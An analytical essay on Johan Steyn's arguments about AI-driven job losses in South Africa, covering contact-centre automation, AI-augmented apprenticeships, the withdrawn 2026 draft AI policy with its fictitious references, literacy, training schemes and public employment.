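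An AI system cannot be sued or dismissed, however good it is, so a person or a company has to be accountable for what it does. South African employers can be liable for unfair discrimination even if they didn't intend it, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, and blaming the software would not help them. Data protection law also limits decisions with serious consequences that are based solely on an automated profile of someone. These rules are a good reason to keep a human in charge, but one manager can answer for a system that does the work of 500 agents.

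Customers may also prefer a person. Neville Cousins, an executive at BPESA, told Business Day that a human agent creates reassurance and trust, while AI "often feels transactional". But *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with AI. If a call costs $5 with a person and 10 cents with AI, a firm with a million calls a year would pay $4.9 million more to have people answer them all. Most firms would probably keep people for their best customers and hardest problems, which would save some jobs, though far fewer than there are now.

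### Dependence on AI

In February 2026 Steyn warned that South African firms were moving from using AI to depending on it. "Adoption is a choice; dependency is a constraint," he wrote. AI was spreading from routine work into risk warnings, staff assessments and strategic forecasts, often in workplaces without even basic rules for its use. He also worried about reliance on foreign suppliers and on models their users cannot inspect. He wanted firms to have people who know when to trust an AI system's output and when to reject it.

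This is a better argument for experienced staff than the one about empathy. Suppose a bank's lending model starts turning down good applicants after a change in the economy. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may notice, but a manager who has only approved the model's scores probably won't. People also overrule machines that are right, though, so the bank would need to check whose decisions turn out better, and in which kinds of case. It might also conclude that it needs only ten good loan officers.

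Steyn blames some of the danger on competitive pressure, which tempts South African firms into technological shortcuts. The 2021 webinar advertisement also gave competition as the reason to automate rapidly. He has not explained how a firm can tell necessary speed from a reckless shortcut, beyond general advice to start with the business problem and a small pilot.

### Why keep staff when a rival does not?

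Fortune cites research in which AI raised hourly productivity by an average of 14%. If two contact centres with 100 agents each achieved that gain, and the first kept everyone, it would need 14% more calls to keep them busy. The second could handle the same number of calls as before with 88 agents (100 ÷ 1.14) and charge less. It may not have to dismiss anyone, because Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts staff turnover in American contact centres at 30% to 45% a year. At 30%, a centre with 100 agents would lose 12 in about five months.

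Steyn would reply that the second centre may automate the wrong things, lack experienced agents when business picks up, or annoy its customers. Any of these could happen. But if the software works and the customers stay, only his ethical argument remains, and the first centre has to pay for acting on it.

The first centre's best chance is to grow. If it serves British or American customers, lower costs may win it work from centres abroad, so it could automate and hire at the same time. Steyn's two demands fit together best in this case, and South Africa's 2025 figures suggest that it happens in practice. A call centre for a South African insurer has less room to grow, because cheaper calls will not bring in many new policyholders.

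CLEVVA's Ryan Falkenberg has a more direct answer in *The Future of Work*, where he argues that companies need incentives to invest in AI that their existing staff can use, instead of automating jobs completely. CLEVVA would gain from such incentives, but he is right that an appeal to conscience is not enough. A subsidy or tax break for firms that keep and retrain their staff would help the first centre match its rival's prices, although some of the money would go to firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

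## What does he ask of schools, universities and government?

Outside the workplace, Steyn's remedies are mostly about education. He wants schools to teach children to question AI, universities to include ethics and adaptability in every qualification, and government to align education and policy with AI. This advice is sensible for young people who already read well and have a fair chance of a job, but it offers much less to everyone else. He also rarely says who should pay for it.

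### What to teach

In *The age of AI*, Steyn (2022) warned that people who do not keep up with technology "risk becoming irrelevant" as workers. The column's introduction listed the abilities in demand, including complex problem-solving, perceptiveness and language. A year later, in *Books, children and a future shaped by AI* (Steyn, 2023), he wrote that he was giving his son engineering games on an iPad, though he thought reading books could coexist with AI.

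Steyn's main complaint is that schools still turn out obedient factory workers. In *How could AI help us reimagine children's education?*, Steyn (2024) described helping his son, then 10, revise for a history exam that mostly tested dates and birthplaces. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain aloud why Gandhi and Mandela mattered, and the boy said, "Oh Daddy, I get it now!" Steyn concluded that AI had given his son an insight his teacher had not, but his evidence was a single study session in which he was also helping the boy.

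He was more specific in April 2025. *From writing code to training AI* (Steyn, 2025) argued that children should still learn to code, but mainly to understand AI. He suggested lessons on how ChatGPT's training data skews accounts of history, on ethical rules for facial recognition, and on finding security flaws in AI-written code. AI systems can now find and fix many such flaws, so the security lesson has dated quickly, though learning to doubt a confident answer should stay useful for longer.

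Steyn is too hard on memorising facts, however, because pupils need knowledge to doubt an answer well. A pupil who has never learnt when Mandela was president will not notice if an AI system gets it wrong. Waldo Krugell, an economist quoted in North-West University's *Education is how we tackle youth unemployment*, made a similar point in 2023. He said a student who has never heard of the "financial rand" of the 1980s will not know to ask AI about it, and so will get a poor essay on exchange-rate crises.

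Steyn wrote in November 2025 that universities must embed "adaptability, ethics and human-centred design into every qualification". He did not explain how lecturers would teach or examine adaptability. He also reported that employers increasingly value micro-credentials, which are short courses in a single skill, but he did not include them in his closing demands.

Some evidence supports shorter courses. Moola (2026), in *South Africa's Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Colliding With The AI Economy*, cites an analysis of about 11 million British vacancies in which university requirements for many AI jobs fell by 15% between 2018 and 2024. Riaz Moola runs the training company HyperionDev, so he gains if employers stop insisting on degrees. Krugell thinks employers can no longer tell from a degree what a student knows once AI has done everyone's writing. Short courses have the same problem, so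 a certificate will be worth more if the student earned it in a supervised test.

### The AI-augmented apprenticeship

Steyn's most interesting proposal, which takes up two sentences of the November 2025 article, is an "AI-augmented apprenticeship" in which a beginner would learn to "supervise, interpret and refine" machines rather than compete with them. He gives no example, but auditing is a good one to try, because he said in Milpark Business School's *MBS presents the Q&A on AI with Prof. Johan Steyn* (2023) that AI could take over repetitive audit work and that accountants should get hands-on training with it.

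Part of a junior audit clerk's job is to match a client's invoices to its orders and delivery notes. Suppose an AI system does this for 10,000 invoices and flags 200 as suspicious. The clerk supervises it by checking those 200 and a random 100 of the 9,800 it passed. She interprets the results by working out whether a supplier billed twice or just changed its numbering. She refines the system by correcting its instructions so that it stops flagging harmless changes.

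Suppose the AI system has wrongly passed 1% of the 9,800 invoices. If the clerk recognises every bad invoice she sees, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one in her sample (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If she recognises only half of them, her chance is 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The check depends heavily on her skill, which clerks used to gain by matching thousands of invoices by hand.

A firm could teach it in other ways. Beginners could match a few hundred invoices themselves before seeing the AI system's answers, then compare the two. Seniors could plant errors in old files and count how many each beginner catches. This would probably work in auditing, where old files come with known answers, but it would be harder in a job such as marketing, where a mistake may not show up for months.

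Giving juniors practice is expensive, and Steyn's article does not discuss how to fund it. Juniors used to learn on work that clients paid for, but few clients will pay a clerk to redo by hand what software has already done. If a firm pays a beginner R15,000 a month for six months of practice, it has spent R90,000 before she does much useful work, and a rival can then hire her. Paying beginners less would shut out those from poor families. Larger South African employers already pay a skills levy of 1% of their payroll and can claim some of it back for training, so the levy would be an obvious source of money.

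There may not be many places either. If one clerk with AI can do the work of ten, the firm needs far fewer clerks, and a second AI system can do some of the checking. Someone must still sign the audit, but that is a senior auditor's job. The need for future seniors could keep a way into the profession open, but most of the junior jobs would not come back.

### The government's AI policy

In April 2024 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies presented a discussion document on a national AI plan. Steyn called it "an impressive document" and a good start (Mzekandaba, 2024, *South Africa’s draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*). The lawyer Lucien Pierce thought it so flawed that the department should rework it before anyone commented. Steyn worried most about schooling. He said the plan would "fall flat" without more on educating children, and he wanted its drafters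 to work with the education minister, teachers and community leaders because a plan could easily fail in rural areas.

He sounded less pleased a few weeks later. His podcast, AI for Business, lists a broadcast interview from May 2024 as "SA's AI Policy discussion document falls short". The most likely reason is schooling, given what he had said in April.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its full *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* on 10 April 2026, which went some way towards meeting his criticism. The draft proposed teaching AI from primary school to university and opening AI community centres. It set out roles for seven public bodies, including the Human Rights Commission and a state investment fund, but left out both education departments. Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official, said later that month that his department would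 work with both.

Officials wanted firms to use AI to augment workers rather than replace them. Mashologu said they would identify the areas AI would affect and introduce retraining there, according to ITWeb's *South Africa’s draft AI policy puts ‘jobs first’ amid automation shift* (2026). He accepted that some people would lose their jobs and hoped they would move into other roles. But the draft's stated vision included both "job creation" and "cost reduction", which can conflict because wages are a large cost for many employers. Steyn faces the same difficulty, since he also wants firms to automate and keep their people.

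Critics concentrated on a proposed requirement to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees an AI system. Bruce von Maltitz, the head of 1Stream, pointed out that a call centre with 1,000 agents could replace 999 of them and still meet that requirement. He sells contact-centre technology and has reason to dislike such rules, but he is right that oversight protects customers far better than jobs. He asked for incentives and retraining instead. The law firm DLA Piper had nearly the opposite worry. Its *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that employers might have had to prevent "unjustifiable displacement", which could intrude on commercial decisions. Officials had deliberately left much of the wording open, so either reading was possible.

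Officials also proposed an "AI insurance superfund", modelled on the state's Road Accident Fund, to compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to say who is liable. A clerk who loses her job to software would probably get nothing from it, because it is clear who dismissed her. DLA Piper asked who would pay for the fund and presumed taxpayers would.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April, 16 days after publishing it. News24 had discovered that some of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, and DLA Piper put the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more. Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In June, Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves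 withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The references were probably generated by AI and never checked. Steyn's apprentices would learn to catch this kind of mistake, which got past senior officials and the Cabinet. The proposals on jobs may still be right, but readers are left unsure what evidence lay behind them.

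Malatsi has promised a new draft of the AI policy by March 2027, Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The draft is due before Cabinet by then, months later than first promised, and the public will be able to comment only afterwards, van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In late November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, while the MPs' committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). In April 2024, almost three years before the March 2027 deadline, Steyn had hoped that significant progress would not take another two or three years.

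### Children who cannot read

In 2021, 81% of South Africa's Grade 4 pupils could not read for meaning in any language, according to an international test that North-West University cites. Those children are now about 15, the age at which Stats SA starts counting people as potential workers. A child who cannot follow a paragraph will learn little from lessons on bias in ChatGPT's training data. Krugell expected ChatGPT to "intensify the competition between the educated" without helping people who cannot read and write to catch up.

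About half of a Grade 1 class eventually passes matric, so many of the four in five children who are behind in Grade 4 must catch up later. But advanced digital training will mostly reach the half who finish school, and they already have a better chance of getting a job.

Steyn comes closest to answering this in *The Enduring Sanctuary*, an undated essay on libraries. He blames poor literacy in rural areas partly on a severe lack of libraries and internet access, and calls for investment in both physical and digital libraries. Books help children who have begun to read, but children also need teachers who can get them started.

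A better reply is that AI could teach children to read. GPT-4o talked to Steyn's son, and a child who cannot read can still listen, answer questions and hear a sentence again as often as necessary. In the withdrawn draft, officials wanted AI translation in all 12 official languages, which might help children whose teachers are not fluent in their home language. Schools should test whether pupils who use an AI tutor read better on paper, without its help, than similar pupils who don't.

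Many of the children who most need better teaching also lack the equipment for it. Steyn said at Milpark in 2023 that many South Africans had no suitable internet, devices or even electricity, and that government did not seem to have a workable plan to fix this soon. A ten-year-old who learns to read well in 2027 will not be looking for work until the mid-2030s, so better teaching, though worthwhile, will not help the 8.6 million people who are unemployed now.

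### Training does not create vacancies

If 100 people apply for ten jobs and a training scheme improves the skills of 50 of them, there are still ten jobs. Even Moola, whose company sells training, warns that South Africa "cannot assume that producing more graduates will automatically translate into employment".

Ayal Belling, a founder of the unemployed people's movement Organising for Work, wrote in *AI is bringing unemployment to the middle class* in February 2026 that 17.1 million South Africans had work. He estimated that the number would be 7.7 million higher, at 24.8 million, if the share of adults in work matched the average for upper-middle-income countries. He agrees with Steyn that firms should adopt AI quickly and that schools and universities should teach it. But he is also an organiser for Progress, a new party that wants enough public employment to guarantee every unemployed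 person a work opportunity.

Skills can attract jobs, which is the best defence of training, but the numbers are small. South Africans can do office work for foreign clients, as the contact centres show, and a firm that cannot find programmers may put off expanding. Filling the 118,000 vacant digital jobs that Collective X counted in 2025 would employ about 1.4% of the people now looking for work, even if every job seeker had the right skills.

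Work experience may help beginners more than a course, because employers ask for experience. The Youth Employment Service (YES) places young people in internships, which companies pay for in exchange for a better score under South Africa's black economic empowerment rules. Craker (2024), the chief executive of the consultancy IQbusiness, put the total at 131,000 internships in five years, against a target of one million. Microsoft had also agreed to work with YES to teach 300,000 young people AI skills.

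These figures count people placed or trained but don't measure what happened to them afterwards. Suppose 45 of every 100 interns have a job a year later, but so do 40 of every 100 similar applicants who missed out. The internship then helped only five of every 100 interns into work. At that rate, 131,000 internships would have put about 6,500 more people in work, and some of those would have taken jobs that others would have got. YES might do much better than this imaginary example, but the number of internships doesn't measure that. The same goes for the number of people trained under Microsoft's plan to train a million Africans, which Steyn cites as a hopeful sign.

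Public employment avoids this problem because the state creates the job, but it is expensive. A part-time job paying R3,000 a month would cost R36 billion a year in wages for a million people, and about R310 billion for all 8.6 million, before any spending on tools and supervisors. The state would also have to find useful work for them, and it may lack the administrative capacity, given that its communications department failed to check a reference list. Belling considers the Presidential Employment Stimulus the best of the government's programmes, but he reports that its leader, Kate Philip, finds budget, focus and clarity of purpose lacking. Expanding public employment gradually, and checking whether participants later find ordinary jobs, would be wiser than guaranteeing jobs immediately. Even a gradual expansion would probably do more for adults who are out of work today than anything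 Steyn proposes.

Belling thinks government has neglected unemployment because of who is unemployed, and that it will act once AI threatens the middle class. If so, the danger is that it will spend the money on graduates. Steyn's proposed apprenticeships in audit firms and better degrees would also mostly help people who finished school.

### Income support

In his November 2025 article, Steyn calls the loss of entry-level work "a social crisis in the making", but he does not discuss how people should live while they wait for a job. South Africa's unemployment insurance pays only workers who have contributed to it. It might support a dismissed claims clerk for some months, but it pays nothing to school-leavers who never got a first job, the group Steyn worries about most. They can get at best a small monthly grant for adults with almost no income. A larger grant would pay for food and the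 taxi fare to an interview, though it would not replace a job.
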